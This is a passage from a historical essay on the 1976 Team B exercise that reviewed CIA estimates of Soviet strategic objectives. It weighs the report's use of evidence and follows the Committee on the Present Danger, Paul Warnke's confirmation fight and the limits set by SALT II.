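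Senator Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, went further and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He based this on PFIAB's correspondence, which he read as showing that members called the estimates deficient because they disagreed with the conclusions. He also argued that the agencies had not needed outside dissent, because the armed services helped write each estimate and often used their right to object to it. He thought the exercise had intimidated people with more balanced opinions.

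Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, defended the one-sided choice of members. He argued that the exercise was meant to find out why past estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. A similar panel in 1962, he suggested, would sensibly have consisted of people who had doubted the missile gap. He also warned that anyone who disliked a panel's findings would call it biased. He preferred to judge an argument by how well it predicted events, and by that standard he thought the estimates of the past dozen years had largely failed.

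Wallop objected to the whole inquiry. He argued that an estimate's quality depends above all on its accuracy, so the committee could not assess two competing estimates while refusing to ask which was right. He said that for ten years estimates had predicted that the Soviet Union would not match American missile numbers, then that it would not go far beyond them, and then that it would not seek the ability to win a nuclear war. Dissenters, he said, had been confined to "little footnotes". He wanted less consensus and several separate teams, each making its best case.

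Moynihan and Wallop were right that advocates can be useful, but advocacy works best when each side has advocates and someone impartial hears them. In 1976 nobody recruited a panel to argue that the estimates were already too pessimistic. Team A was trying to write one document for agencies that disagreed, not to argue a case. PFIAB, which heard the results, had asked for the exercise because it believed the estimates were too low.

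Wallop's argument about accuracy also proves less than he thought. He took the word "predetermined" as an accusation of dishonesty, but the committee's finding does not require anyone to have been dishonest. If ten people who already hold a view examine the evidence and report that it supports them, a reader learns little from their agreement, even if they are sincere and turn out to be right. The committee could not have determined in 1978 whether Team B was right, because the Soviet records that bear on the question only became available later.

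Hart's charge of a deliberate political effort is harder to establish. The committee as a whole did not adopt it, and Pipes called it slander. In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner describes what he calls indirect politicisation, which does not require a plot. In his account, the Ford administration left the choice of Team B's members and the direction of its work largely to outspoken critics of détente, who could be expected to produce a bleak assessment without any instruction. Rovner thinks that outside scrutiny could have been valuable in principle, because it makes analysts state their assumptions, but that the choice of members wasted the opportunity. His account fits most of the record. However, Bush's agency chose the chairman and approved every member, so the administration could have insisted on a more varied panel but did not.

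### What happened to the estimates afterwards

Team B had sent PFIAB its own proposals. It wanted to take the estimates away from the CIA and put them under an official in the President's office. It also wanted a team of outsiders to play the adversary, perhaps every second year at first, with different members each time. Finally, it suggested that every major estimate carry an annex on how earlier estimates had fared over the previous two to ten years, written by analysts who had not worked on them. Wohlstetter had checked the defence secretaries' past forecasts in a similar way, and such a review would not have depended on anyone's opinion of the Soviet Union.

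Carter abolished PFIAB in 1977. Pipes suspected that the Senate committee's hostile first draft had given Stansfield Turner, the new Director of Central Intelligence, a reason to get rid of his overseers. Pulcini says the new administration abolished the board because it thought the board was too open to hawkish pressure and that the Senate committee now did the same job. Nobody repeated the exercise in its original form. Turner set up a National Intelligence Council to coordinate the estimates, with the Harvard scholar Robert Bowie as its chairman, and the National Security Council formally took over choosing their subjects and dates. Pulcini sees this as the end of a reform that began under Johnson. The estimators had a central body again, but they now worked much more closely with the policymakers whom the old Office of National Estimates had tried to keep at a distance.

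Stoertz wrote in 1986 that his successors used outside consultants more widely than he had, as advisers rather than competitors, and chose people with a broader range of views than the 1976 panels had. He and Pipes both thought the later estimates were better than those he had supervised. The later estimates covered Soviet military doctrine more fully, and Stoertz credited the outside panels with part of that change.

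## What the Team B report argued and how it used evidence

In 1986 Pipes could describe Team B's report only in general terms, because it was still secret. It is now public, with some passages removed, as the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976). Team B was asked to examine the data behind the estimate and determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the drafters believed. If so, the team was also to explain where the estimates had gone wrong. This was a low bar, because people can make a good case for something false, and nobody asked the team whether an equally good case existed for the official view.

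The members had at most twelve weeks, which they admitted was too short and had left flaws in the report. They also said that the organisers had picked them for their "more somber view" of the Soviet threat, but that they had tried to be objective. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American defence think tank, was less open about this selection when it reprinted much of the summary in 2025 and argued that the faults Team B found still distort American intelligence. NIPP's *Intelligence Report of Team B* replaces the sentence about how the organisers chose the members with an ellipsis, but keeps the claim of objectivity that follows.

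Team B limited itself to asking what Soviet leaders were trying to do. It chose not to attempt a net assessment (a comparison of both sides' forces) or to judge whether Moscow was likely to succeed.

### The argument from photographs to war aims

The Team B report begins its argument with how American intelligence collected information, which was mostly through satellites and listening devices. Human sources were rare, often suspected of spreading Soviet disinformation, and sometimes too sensitive for the estimates' drafters to use. The agencies therefore knew a good deal about Soviet weapons but little about Soviet motives, and they wrote mostly about the weapons. Team B thought the agencies had put more work into studying each Soviet ICBM than into asking why Moscow wanted such a force.

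But analysts cannot leave a country's purpose out of an estimate. Describing a missile as a deterrent, for example, already involves a judgment about its owner's intentions. Team B argued that analysts who do not state such judgments will borrow them from their own society. It called this habit mirror-imaging and considered it perhaps the gravest single cause of error in the estimates. It traced the habit to American commerce, democracy and geography. In its view, Americans expected both parties to gain from a deal because they were a trading nation, found rule by an elite unnatural because they lived in a democracy, and saw war as an interruption of normal life because they had oceans on either side.

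Team B said these assumptions had led the drafters to see the Soviet Union as a country that armed itself because it feared invasion, wanted enough weapons to deter an attack, and mostly reacted to American programmes. In this view, Moscow would relax once it reached parity and spend more on its consumers.

An annex traces this picture through the estimates from 1962 to 1975 and contains some of the team's best evidence. The drafters repeatedly expected Moscow to want little more than it already had. In 1964 they did not believe that the Soviet Union aimed to match the United States in intercontinental weapons. In 1966 only the Air Force, in a footnote, predicted that Soviet leaders would refuse to remain inferior. In 1971 the drafters thought it unlikely that Soviet programmes followed a carefully considered strategy.

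The annex also shows how much the drafters' views had changed by 1975. They now wrote that Soviet forces had gone well beyond the minimum needed for deterrence and would probably pose a major threat to Minuteman in the early 1980s. They also asked whether Soviet leaders wanted some form of nuclear superiority. Team B acknowledged the change but complained that the drafters still judged everything by whether the United States could retaliate. By then the two sides disagreed more about the purpose of Soviet weapons than about the weapons themselves.

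Team B based its account of Soviet strategy on Soviet doctrine, Russian history and the Soviet political system. It argued that Soviet strategists followed Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who treated war as a continuation of politics, and so saw nuclear missiles as one instrument among many, along with trade, propaganda, foreign Communist parties and conventional armies. According to Team B, Soviet leaders judged their position by the "correlation of forces", a running comparison of military, economic, political and social strength. Under Soviet doctrine, they were to be careful and play for time when the comparison was unfavourable, and were obliged to press their advantage when it was favourable.

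Team B therefore explained Soviet caution differently. It argued that Moscow had backed down in past crises because it was weaker, and would take more risks as it grew stronger. Team B thought this might already be happening, citing the Soviet threat to intervene in the Middle East in October 1973 and Soviet support for one side in Angola's civil war. It also rejected the idea that a history of being invaded had made Russia defensive, saying that Russia had probably invaded other countries more often than they had invaded it.

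The team concluded that the Soviet Union wanted as much strategic superiority as it could get, including the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It conceded that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader until 1964, had seemed to accept mutual deterrence, but thought he did so because the United States was far ahead. According to the team, Soviet strategists debated until at least the mid-1960s whether a nuclear war could be won, and those who believed it could prevailed.

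Team B wrote that Soviet leaders meant to avoid nuclear war if they could. It argued that they expected superiority to be useful in peacetime, because it would intimidate smaller countries and make Washington hesitate to defend its allies. Team B believed that if Soviet leaders were unable to build a force that could win a war, they would settle for an advantage large enough to leave them less afraid than the Americans of using nuclear weapons first.

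Team B also raised the possibility of a threat "cresting, say, in 1980 to 1983", on top of the longer-term danger. It reasoned that the Soviet effort was expensive, economic hopes in the Soviet bloc had been disappointed, and the West might at some point start to catch up. Team B published no calculation behind these years, though they match the drafters' own warning about Minuteman. It also wrote that within ten years Soviet leaders "may well expect" enough superiority to challenge vital Western interests directly. Both forecasts are hedged, and events alone could not easily refute the second because it is about what Soviet leaders would believe.

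### Economic limits and civil defence

Team B supported its argument with ten short papers on Soviet weapons and defences. It chose which parts of the estimates to quote there, so its summaries of the official view deserve some caution.

Every estimate of Soviet attack forces since 1962 had stated that cost was holding the programmes back. The 1962 estimate described how to divide resources between military and civilian needs as an active issue among top Soviet leaders. Team B replied that the drafters had no documents to show this. The known disputes over military money were between branches of the armed forces, such as the navy and the army. Team B also cited a source who had seen the Soviet military budget for 1970, which turned out to be twice the American estimate. It concluded that defence had almost the first claim on a "large and expanding" national product, and that civilian needs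 were unlikely to limit strategic forces in the foreseeable future.

Team B was right to ask for evidence of the civilian pressure, but its own inference from the budget was weak. The new, higher estimate of the military's share of national output was evidence of a stronger will to arm, but also of a heavier burden, because it left less for the factories and research on which future weapons depend. Team B drew only the first conclusion. Its forecast for 1980 to 1983 relied on the costs of the Soviet effort and on economic disappointment in the bloc, which is hard to reconcile with the report's treatment of the economy as no real limit.

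The same paper contains Team B's most serious charge of political bias. In 1967 the drafters said that cost would force Moscow to make hard choices about missile defence. A year later, with arms talks in prospect, they played down this constraint and expected heavy spending if no agreement came. By 1971 they had stopped mentioning it. After the ABM Treaty they never asked whether Moscow would spend the savings on other weapons. Team B saw a "strong circumstantial case" that American policy had shaped the estimates. It was right to raise the question about the savings, but the rest of the charge is less persuasive, because a treaty limiting missile defence is also a legitimate reason to change a forecast of spending on it.

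Civil defence gave Team B a stronger case. Between 1966 and 1974 the drafters left it out of the summaries that most policymakers read. When it did appear, they gave it one sentence, assuring readers that Soviet civil defence could not prevent massive casualties and economic breakdown. They thought the Soviet public was apathetic and the plans would need several days' warning to work. Team B knew of no serious study supporting the claim. It cited satellite photographs of shelters in built-up areas and of factories hardened against blast, as well as recent emigrants' accounts of more training and practice evacuations. The effort had grown since the Defence Ministry took charge of it in September 1971, and Team B put its cost at about $1 billion a year.

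Team B inferred from this that Soviet leaders rejected MAD. It argued that a government willing to accept its own vulnerability would not spend heavily to reduce it. The effort grew as the ABM Treaty approached, which Team B thought was probably no coincidence. Moscow may have reasoned that it would outbuild the United States in shelters but not in interceptors.

The shelters are good evidence that Soviet planners took nuclear war seriously and wanted to limit the damage, but not that they were confident of victory, since a government that fears an attack has the same reason to build them. Team B also assumed too readily that Soviet plans would work. It cited a 1969 Soviet manual that put possible losses at 5 to 8 per cent of the urban population, and said that analyses by the US Strategic Air Command supported the figure. It saw no reason to doubt that Moscow would reach its goal of holding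 casualties to an acceptable level, yet it also complained that the American government had never properly studied the programme. Spending of a billion dollars a year came to about four dollars per Soviet citizen, which makes Team B's confidence hard to justify, though it does not settle what the shelters could do.

### The Backfire bomber

Backfire was NATO's name for a new Soviet bomber, the Tu-22M. The CIA thought its main targets would be in Europe and China. The agency's latest study, based on twelve observed missions, estimated that the bomber could fly out about 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles and still return without refuelling. Most of the intelligence agencies put this radius at about 2,800 miles. Some officials thought a radius much below 3,000 miles would severely limit the bomber's use against the United States.

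Team B argued that this dispute hardly mattered, because every Backfire that American intelligence had seen carried a probe for refuelling in the air. Two refuellings would take even the least capable version beyond a radius of 3,000 miles, and Soviet engineers seemed to be turning a transport aircraft, the Il-76, into a tanker. The team also expected Soviet factories to build perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984. It considered this too many for Europe and China alone, since a smaller aircraft, the Fencer, already covered most of the important NATO targets. Actual production fell well short of the forecast.

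This is one of the fairer papers, because it includes observations that could have changed a reader's mind either way. Team B listed the evidence against its own view, including the small tanker fleet, the rarity of refuelling practice, the short flights and the lack of training at Arctic bases. It concluded that the designers had probably wanted a plane that could do both jobs, and that the aircraft's real role might not be clear until more units had it.

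The paper also contains a good example of mirror-imaging by Team B itself. The American FB-111 had a shorter unrefuelled radius than even the lowest figure for the Backfire, but the US Air Force planned to refuel it on the way and use it against the Soviet Union. Team B took this as a reason to count the Backfire as a strategic bomber too. The comparison works as an argument about fair definitions in SALT, but treating it as evidence of Soviet intentions assumes that Soviet planners would use the Backfire as American planners used the FB-111.

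### Submarines and missing evidence

Anti-submarine warfare mattered more than the other three subjects, because a war-winning strategy would look much more practical if the Soviet Navy could find American missile submarines. The 1975 estimate found "little potential" for Soviet success in detecting or tracking these submarines in the open ocean over the next ten years. It and earlier estimates had also reported a large Soviet research effort and warned that American knowledge of it was poor.

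Team B thought the forecast was too firm given how little was known. The Soviet Union had fallen behind in acoustic detection, the use of underwater sound to find submarines. Team B believed the Soviets had therefore concentrated since the mid-1960s on other methods, such as magnetism, radar, lasers and the disturbances a submarine leaves in the water. American scientists had done little work on some of these. The team pointed to Navy and Defense Intelligence Agency studies that it thought the drafters had neglected, and to an American experiment that doubled the range of airborne magnetic detection to a mile or more. That is still a short range for searching an open ocean, but the experiment suggested that the technology could improve.

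Team B wrote that, given so much Soviet spending, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand". It suggested that the explanation "could be that the Soviets have, in fact, deployed some operational non-acoustic systems", and that more might follow in the next few years. Critics often cite this passage to show that Team B treated missing evidence as a sign of concealment.

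The charge is sound as a criticism of those sentences. The two obvious explanations for why nobody had seen a Soviet system were that the research had not yet worked, or that it had worked and American intelligence had missed the result. Team B mentioned only the second. A failure to find something can leave its probability unchanged, but cannot raise it. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30 per cent chance that a hidden system exists, and thinks American intelligence would have spotted such a system half the time. After finding nothing, the analyst should lower the chance to about 18 per cent. If American intelligence could never have spotted it, the chance stays at 30 per cent. The size of the Soviet programme might still justify a higher starting figure.

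The charge is less fair to the paper as a whole, because Team B's conclusion did not depend on the hidden system. Team B said, sensibly, that nobody could forecast Soviet success with any assurance until neutral scientists had reviewed all the evidence, including material the Navy kept to itself. But it overstated its disagreement with the drafters by saying they had implied a probability of zero, when they had written that the potential was small.

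The charge also does not describe the report in general. In the other three papers, Team B worked from a budget figure, photographs of shelters, and an aircraft that American intelligence had watched in flight. Its usual fault there was to choose the most threatening explanation of something real. The paper on mobile missiles predicted that Moscow would hide components, but it based this on concealment that American intelligence had already seen in the programme.

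### Doctrine as evidence

Anyone who estimates a threat from weapons alone is already assuming something about their owner. This point is hard to dispute, and the best defence of Team B's method starts from it. Pipes's example was a knife, which means one thing in the hands of a chef and another in the hands of a gang leader. He thought analysts could judge an owner's intentions in two ways. They could ask what the owners, with their particular history and beliefs, are likely to want, or they could ask what we would want in their place. The first is harder but better, and it requires evidence about how the owners think.

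Pipes argued that Soviet military writing expressed official views because it was strictly censored. In journals such as *Voennaia mysl'* (Military Thought), officers writing for one another mostly ignored MAD and discussed how to win. They argued that nuclear missiles could decide a war at the outset, whereas earlier wars had required a long series of victories. A government that taught its own officers a false doctrine would risk confusing the people who had to carry out its plans. Pipes made the case publicly in a 1977 essay, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". A post on the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) recommends the essay as a livelier summary than the report.

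Some of the people Team B criticised accepted much of this. The staff reviewers of 1977, whose draft the CIA has released, upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. They found that the agencies had neglected the study of doctrine in the later 1960s and had been slow to rebuild it, because the agencies had few experts and their readers wanted hard facts. Soviet strategists had tried a doctrine of assured destruction under Khrushchev and dropped it in the mid-1960s. The reviewers wrote that analysts who had studied how the Soviet missile forces grew out of the artillery would have been more prepared to expect Moscow to want more missiles than the United States.

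The reviewers also agreed that the estimates treated Soviet programmes too much in isolation from one another. They thought mirror-imaging had affected the work on civil defence and defence costs to some degree, but not the work on submarines, where the drafters had reached their conclusion by analysis. They rejected the charge of political bias, and noted that the agencies still had no data, and little analysis, on what limited Soviet arms production. This weakened the case for the drafters' confidence that the build-up would stop and, equally, for Team B's confidence that it would continue.

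Their main complaint was that Team B's alternative was "asserted, not documented". The declassified text supports this complaint. Team B quoted the American estimates dozens of times, with paragraph numbers, but very little Soviet writing. Its main example in the chapter on doctrine is a passage saying that policy determines military strategy. Even a Soviet leader who put avoiding nuclear war above almost everything else could have agreed with it. Censors may have removed other quotations, but the public text contains little evidence for a thesis about what Soviet strategists believed.

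Pipes later also cited Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who had helped create the Soviet hydrogen bomb and became a dissident. Sakharov wrote in 1975 that multiple warheads would make a first strike by either side advantageous and relatively safe. He was describing what the weapons made possible, so his warning supports the arms controllers' theory at least as well as it supports Pipes.

### Betts's objection

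Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, argued in *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007) that Pipes had compared Soviet war plans with American political aims, and Soviet operational doctrine with American public talk about MAD. A fair comparison would have been between the two countries' war plans. Betts distinguished between how a country would fight a war and what it wants to achieve politically. Almost nobody disputed that Soviet war plans were offensive and aimed at the greatest possible advantage. On political aims, there were many more signs that Soviet leaders wanted to avoid nuclear war at nearly any cost.

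Team B's own paper on missiles supports him. It noted in passing that American planners treated assured destruction as a reserve capability and only one of several standards for their forces. If American plans also went beyond retaliation against cities, Soviet plans that did so were less distinctive than the rest of the report suggests. Both governments could have prepared to fight a nuclear war while hoping never to fight one.

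Team B had a partial answer. It held that Soviet leaders did not separate military from political aims as Betts does, and it devoted a chapter to their political goals. It also thought they would use superiority to intimidate, which they could do without wanting a war. Betts's distinction does not rule that out, but it does mean that offensive war plans cannot establish Soviet political aims, and Team B often wrote as though they did. To show that Moscow would take greater political risks with better weapons, the team needed evidence of how Soviet leaders weighed those risks. It offered mainly two recent cases, the Middle East and Angola.

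### What could have counted against the thesis

Team B had an explanation ready for most of the evidence that seemed to contradict it.

| Soviet behaviour | Team B's explanation |
|---|---|
| Backing down in crises | Moscow was still too weak |
| Telling Westerners that nuclear war would destroy both sides | The speakers wanted to influence foreign opinion |
| Signing arms agreements | Moscow would probably have made the same choices anyway, or gained more by restraining Washington |
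| Setbacks in foreign policy | These affected Moscow's chances of success, not its aims |

Each explanation is plausible, and some may have been correct. But if all of them were accepted, Soviet leaders could do little to show that they were satisfied with parity. The drafters' reasoning had a similar weakness in the 1960s, when they repeatedly expected the build-up to stop.

Still, parts of the thesis could be tested. If the Soviet Union built few tankers and kept the Backfire away from Arctic bases, an intercontinental role for the bomber would look unlikely. If economic trouble slowed the growth of strategic forces, the paper on economic limits would be wrong. If Moscow gained on the United States through the early 1980s without becoming bolder, the theory about the correlation of forces would look doubtful. Team B could have listed such conditions, with dates, in 1976 and asked later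 analysts to check them.

Team B held that Communist leaders could not tell their own officials something very different from what they meant. Under that rule, the most direct test of the team's thesis would have been secret Soviet papers or discussions. If these showed the leadership treating nuclear war as unwinnable, they would have counted heavily against the thesis, and nobody could have dismissed them as propaganda for foreigners.

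## The Committee on the Present Danger and the fight over SALT II, 1976 to 1979

Team B's report stayed secret, but several team members soon argued the same case in public through the CPD. The committee announced itself on 11 November 1976, nine days after Carter's election, with a statement called *Common Sense and the Common Danger*. The statement described a "Soviet drive for dominance" and warned that the United States could become isolated and have to choose between war and surrender.

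They took their name from a committee that James Conant, the president of Harvard, had set up in 1950, during the Korean War. Conant's group campaigned for the large military build-up that Nitze had called for in NSC-68, a secret government paper. Militarist Monitor's *Committee on the Present Danger* (1989), a critical profile of the later CPD, calls the first committee's three months of broadcasts in 1951 a "scare campaign". According to the archivists' history that accompanies the Hoover Institution's *Committee on the Present Danger records*, the two groups had no organisational connection. The CPD's more immediate model was a citizens' committee that had supported the Vietnam War in the 1960s. Its director, Charles Tyroler, took the same job at the CPD.

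The 1976 group also opposed arms talks that presidents of both parties had pursued, whereas the private citizens in the 1950 group had promoted a build-up that senior officials already wanted. The Institute for China-America Studies' *Will It Be a Cold War Redux* (2021) labels Conant's 1950 group "CPD-I". Another committee adopted the name in 2019 to campaign about China.

### From a Democratic faction to a committee of both parties

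The CPD grew out of a quarrel among Democrats. After Vietnam, many in the party wanted lower defence spending and fewer commitments abroad. The Coalition for a Democratic Majority (1975), a group of Democrats who opposed this turn, argued in April 1975 that liberals should support a larger defence effort. Eugene Rostow, a former under secretary of state, was one of the two people who presented its statement. In *Interview with Eugene Rostow* (1986), recorded for the television history *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he said that the Coalition had made no progress inside the party and that he and his colleagues decided they needed Republicans too.

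The committee's founders started work well before its launch. The Online Archive of California's inventory of the committee's papers lists drafts of the launch statement from December 1975 and six meetings between March and September 1976. The official founding meeting followed on 19 October. Rostow said they waited until after the election to go public because people would otherwise have asked which candidate they favoured.

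The first drafts were written eight months before Team B first met, so the CPD did not form its view of the Soviet Union from the secret evidence that Team B read. Nitze, who belonged to both groups, had already set out the main argument in Foreign Affairs in January 1976. But Team B's work added to the standing of the people who made the argument. Pipes, Van Cleave and Kohler also joined the CPD, and when they wrote or spoke for it, audiences knew they had seen the intelligence.

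### Members, money and staff

People could join only by invitation, and the committee mostly invited public figures. Rostow chaired its executive committee and Nitze ran its policy studies. Other members included Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson; the industrialist David Packard; the union leader Lane Kirkland; and Norman Podhoretz, editor of the magazine Commentary. Zbigniew Brzezinski, later Carter's national security adviser, declined Rostow's invitation because he was already advising Carter.

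The committee had members from both parties and endorsed no candidate, but its members' views on the Soviet Union were much less varied than their party affiliations. This was less of a fault than it had been in Team B, because the committee openly advocated a position and nobody had asked it to judge evidence for the government.

According to Militarist Monitor, Packard gave money to start the committee, which then accepted no more than $10,000 a year from any one source. Foundations also contributed, including the Scaife family trusts and the Smith Richardson Foundation. The Online Archive of California's inventory lists a file for contributions that the committee declined or returned. Militarist Monitor puts the 1984 budget at $300,000, from about 1,100 contributors, or roughly $270 each. This figure is only a rough guide to what the committee spent on the SALT II treaty, because it comes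 from well after that debate.

Tyroler ran a small office. The inventory lists about 19 employees over 16 years, including secretaries and researchers. The members supplied most of the expertise.

### How the committee worked

The CPD published a pamphlet every few months and often held a press conference on the same day. Some pamphlets were short policy statements, but *Is America Becoming Number 2?*, from October 1978, was a longer comparison of American and Soviet forces, with tables. F. P. Hoeber did most of the drafting, which began in August 1977. In March 1979 the committee answered the State Department and ACDA directly with a pamphlet assessing whether the official case for the treaty was sound.

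The committee also looked for audiences that could pass its message on. Early in 1979 it briefed representatives of military associations and then of women's organisations. Pipes, Nitze and Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a former head of the Navy, spoke to the second group. That March it published a national poll on SALT II, three months before Carter signed the treaty, so respondents were judging an agreement without a final text. Ronald Reagan, while preparing another run for president, had already quoted the committee's warnings on the radio in May 1977.

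Nitze's security clearances made him valuable to the CPD. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, explains that he kept them because he did contract work for the CIA and the Defense Department. In November 1978, Stansfield Turner, the Director of Central Intelligence, invited him to a classified discussion of how to verify arms agreements, while Nitze was publicly attacking the administration's treaty.

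The administration also read what the committee wrote. On 8 July 1977, two days after the CPD published a pamphlet on SALT, Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to Carter why the Minuteman III production line should close. He pointed out that even Nitze's committee was looking ahead to the MX, a planned new missile.

The CPD's leading members fit much of Haas's definition of an epistemic community while opposing the government's policy. They shared beliefs about what made war likely, used the same kinds of calculation as the officials they criticised, and could get a meeting with the President.

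### The case against Paul Warnke

In July 1976 Carter invited a group of defence advisers to his mother's house in Plains, Georgia. Paul Warnke told him that the nuclear balance was not too bad and that a permanent SALT agreement was the best way to keep it from getting worse. Nitze disagreed with most of what he heard. He predicted that by the mid-1980s the American forces that survived a Soviet first strike could kill only 4.5 per cent of the Soviet population. Other advisers replied that he was describing the worst case and relying on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting.

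Brown recalled that when he later suggested Nitze for a Pentagon post, Carter refused, citing that meeting. *The Nitze Scenario* attributes part of Nitze's campaign against Carter to spite. Resentment may explain how harshly Nitze attacked, but not what he believed, because he had published the same argument while he still hoped to work for a Democratic president.

Carter chose Warnke to direct ACDA and lead the SALT delegation. He was the arms-control community's first choice, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Warnke Nomination* (FAS Public Interest Report, 1977). The Coalition for a Democratic Majority was already aggrieved because, by its own count, the new administration had given its candidates only 3 of 50 positions. It prepared an unsigned memorandum accusing Warnke of favouring unilateral disarmament.

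The pause in new weapons that Warnke had proposed in his 1975 reply to Wohlstetter was limited to six months. According to the FAS Public Interest Report, one excerpt in the memorandum used 13 ellipses and left out the time limits. The Federation was on Warnke's side, but its charge is specific, and it is serious because a six-month pause that depends on the other side's response is a different policy from disarming unilaterally.

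Senator John Danforth, a Missouri Republican, had not decided how to vote on Warnke's nomination. He told his colleagues that they were "voting for a philosophy even more than for an individual", according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Warnke Nomination* (1977). He feared that the Senate would confirm Warnke out of respect for his ability, let him negotiate a treaty, and then reject the treaty. He asked the committee to hear from Nitze.

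### Nitze's testimony

Nitze testified on 9 February 1977. According to the transcript, he said he spoke only for himself and had no active connection with the Coalition, although the Federation's account describes him as appearing for it. Two days earlier, he had written to the committee that Warnke might not be a competent judge of weapons or strategy, and that one man should not hold both jobs. After watching Warnke's testimony on television, he said Warnke should not hold either.

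Nitze's main complaint was that Warnke had changed his position to get confirmed. Warnke had spent seven years opposing almost every improvement in American nuclear weapons, Nitze said, and now claimed that he would not let the Soviet Union gain superiority. Nitze suspected that Warnke was using an unusually strict definition of "superiority", under which a country is superior only if it can destroy nearly all of its opponent's weapons and intercept the rest. The United States had never had such an advantage, even during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but Nitze believed that a smaller advantage had let it act with confidence then.

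Danforth asked Nitze whether nuclear war was unthinkable. Nitze answered that the Soviet Union did not want one, and added, "No aggressor wants war. He would prefer to enter your country unopposed." He compared nuclear weapons to a queen in chess, which can protect other pieces without moving. This was the CPD's central argument. Like Team B, its leaders feared that superiority would make Soviet leaders bolder in peacetime, and they expected an American president to back down. They were mostly not predicting a surprise attack.

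Nitze was open to some forms of arms control. He told the senators that he would gladly scrap every existing ICBM on both sides if each country could instead build 5,000 small ones, too light to carry more than one warhead, so that neither side would gain by firing first. He had proposed this to Soviet officials, who refused to give up their large missiles.

Some senators thought Warnke's opinions were unimportant because the President would decide policy. Nitze replied that every useful initiative in the ABM Treaty had come from the delegation, which then obtained Washington's approval. That is a good reason to care about a negotiator's beliefs, though Kissinger had bypassed the delegation to settle much of SALT I.

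Warnke wrote to the committee that Nitze "has failed to understand my position". He testified that he favoured rough equivalence between the two sides and would accept no agreement that Washington could not verify. But the charge that he had shifted had some basis, as a dispute about a comma showed. In 1972 he had told the Senate that there was no purpose in a numerical superiority, which could not be turned into military capability or political potential. The comma before "which" makes this a claim that numerical superiority is useless in general. When Warnke quoted the sentence in 1977, he left the comma out, so that the claim covered only superiority that had no military or political use. He explained that the original had been spoken and that the comma should never have been there.

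Nitze had been in a similar position at his own confirmation hearing in 1963, when senators questioned him about a speech in which he suggested placing American nuclear bombers and missiles under the authority of the United Nations General Assembly. He distanced himself from the proposal. When Senator Strom Thurmond later brought up the change in his views, Nitze said conditions had changed and he had not. Warnke gave a similar answer in 1977.

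### The two votes

Although the Foreign Relations Committee had jurisdiction over the nomination, Senators Henry Jackson and Sam Nunn pressed the Armed Services Committee, where Warnke had more opponents, to hold its own hearings. The committee questioned Warnke for two days and then heard from witnesses against him, while the administration declined to send anyone to defend him. Nitze also testified. He conceded several times that Warnke's past statements would not hinder him as a negotiator, but the press paid more attention to an exchange in which Nitze seemed to say he was a better American than Warnke. In his memoir, Nitze said he had misheard the question.

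The direct-mail organiser Richard Viguerie sent 500,000 letters opposing Warnke's nomination, and a great many people wrote to the Senate in response. Warnke's supporters circulated a list of about 80 prominent people who vouched for him, including William Colby, the former Director of Central Intelligence. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine said in a speech that he had read all of Warnke's testimony himself before supporting him (Congressional Record, 1977). The CPD also opposed Warnke, but the memorandum and the mass mailing came from other groups, so it is difficult to tell how much the CPD contributed to the campaign.

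On 9 March, the Senate approved Warnke as chief negotiator by 58 to 40, according to the roll-call database Voteview (*Key Vote 95th Congress > Senate > Vote 41*). Voteview records the vote on the ACDA post as 70 to 29 (*95th Congress > Senate > Vote 42*).

A nominee needs a simple majority, but a treaty needs two-thirds of the senators who vote, so 34 can block one if all 100 vote. Forty had just voted against Warnke, who would negotiate the treaty. *Welcoming Warnke*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, reported that administration officials had wanted two-thirds of the Senate to back him as a sign that a treaty could pass. The vote was an imperfect forecast, because a senator might distrust Warnke and still accept the treaty he negotiated. But it gave Jackson and the CPD reason to think they could win, and it showed Carter that he would need to change some minds.

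Warnke took office on 14 March 1977 and, according to the State Department's *Paul Culliton Warnke*, left at the end of October 1978, before the negotiations ended.

### An early chance of agreement

Later that March, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance took two proposals to Moscow. One included deep cuts, and Rostow remembered it as a promising start. Soviet leaders rejected both, and the administration returned to a more modest approach. Rostow concluded that Carter cared more about reaching an agreement than about whether it was a good one.

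Nitze had written to Carter on 16 March to explain what a good agreement would require. President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had agreed at Vladivostok in 1974 to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. Nitze argued that lowering these numbers would make war more likely unless the Soviet advantage in throw-weight also shrank. He said it was "not conceivable" that Moscow would accept such cuts in the near future, so he wanted Washington to build first, starting with missiles it could move among many shelters.

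This argument meant that Carter could negotiate almost no treaty that Nitze would endorse. If a treaty had to remove the Soviet advantage, and Moscow would not give it up until the United States had rearmed, any treaty before that rearmament was a bad one. Nitze may have been right, but his argument meant that the details of the draft mattered less to the CPD than the group's detailed criticisms suggested.

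Carter did not reply to the letter. He met Nitze, Rostow and other CPD members on 4 August 1977 and wrote in his diary that they "insinuated that we were on the verge of catastrophe". Brown and Brzezinski met Nitze and Zumwalt again later that month. Nitze argued that a war in which 100 million Soviet citizens and 70 million Americans died would differ greatly from one with the figures reversed, and that each government would act accordingly. Brown told Carter that he disagreed. He doubted that anyone could tell two such outcomes apart in advance, because the estimates were so uncertain.

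### What SALT II limited

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It was to run until the end of 1985.

| What the treaty limited | Ceiling for each side |
|---|---|
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 |
| Launchers for missiles with MIRVs, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Launchers for missiles with MIRVs, on land and at sea | 1,200 |
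| Launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs | 820 |
| Warheads on one ICBM | The number already tested on that type, and never more than 10 |
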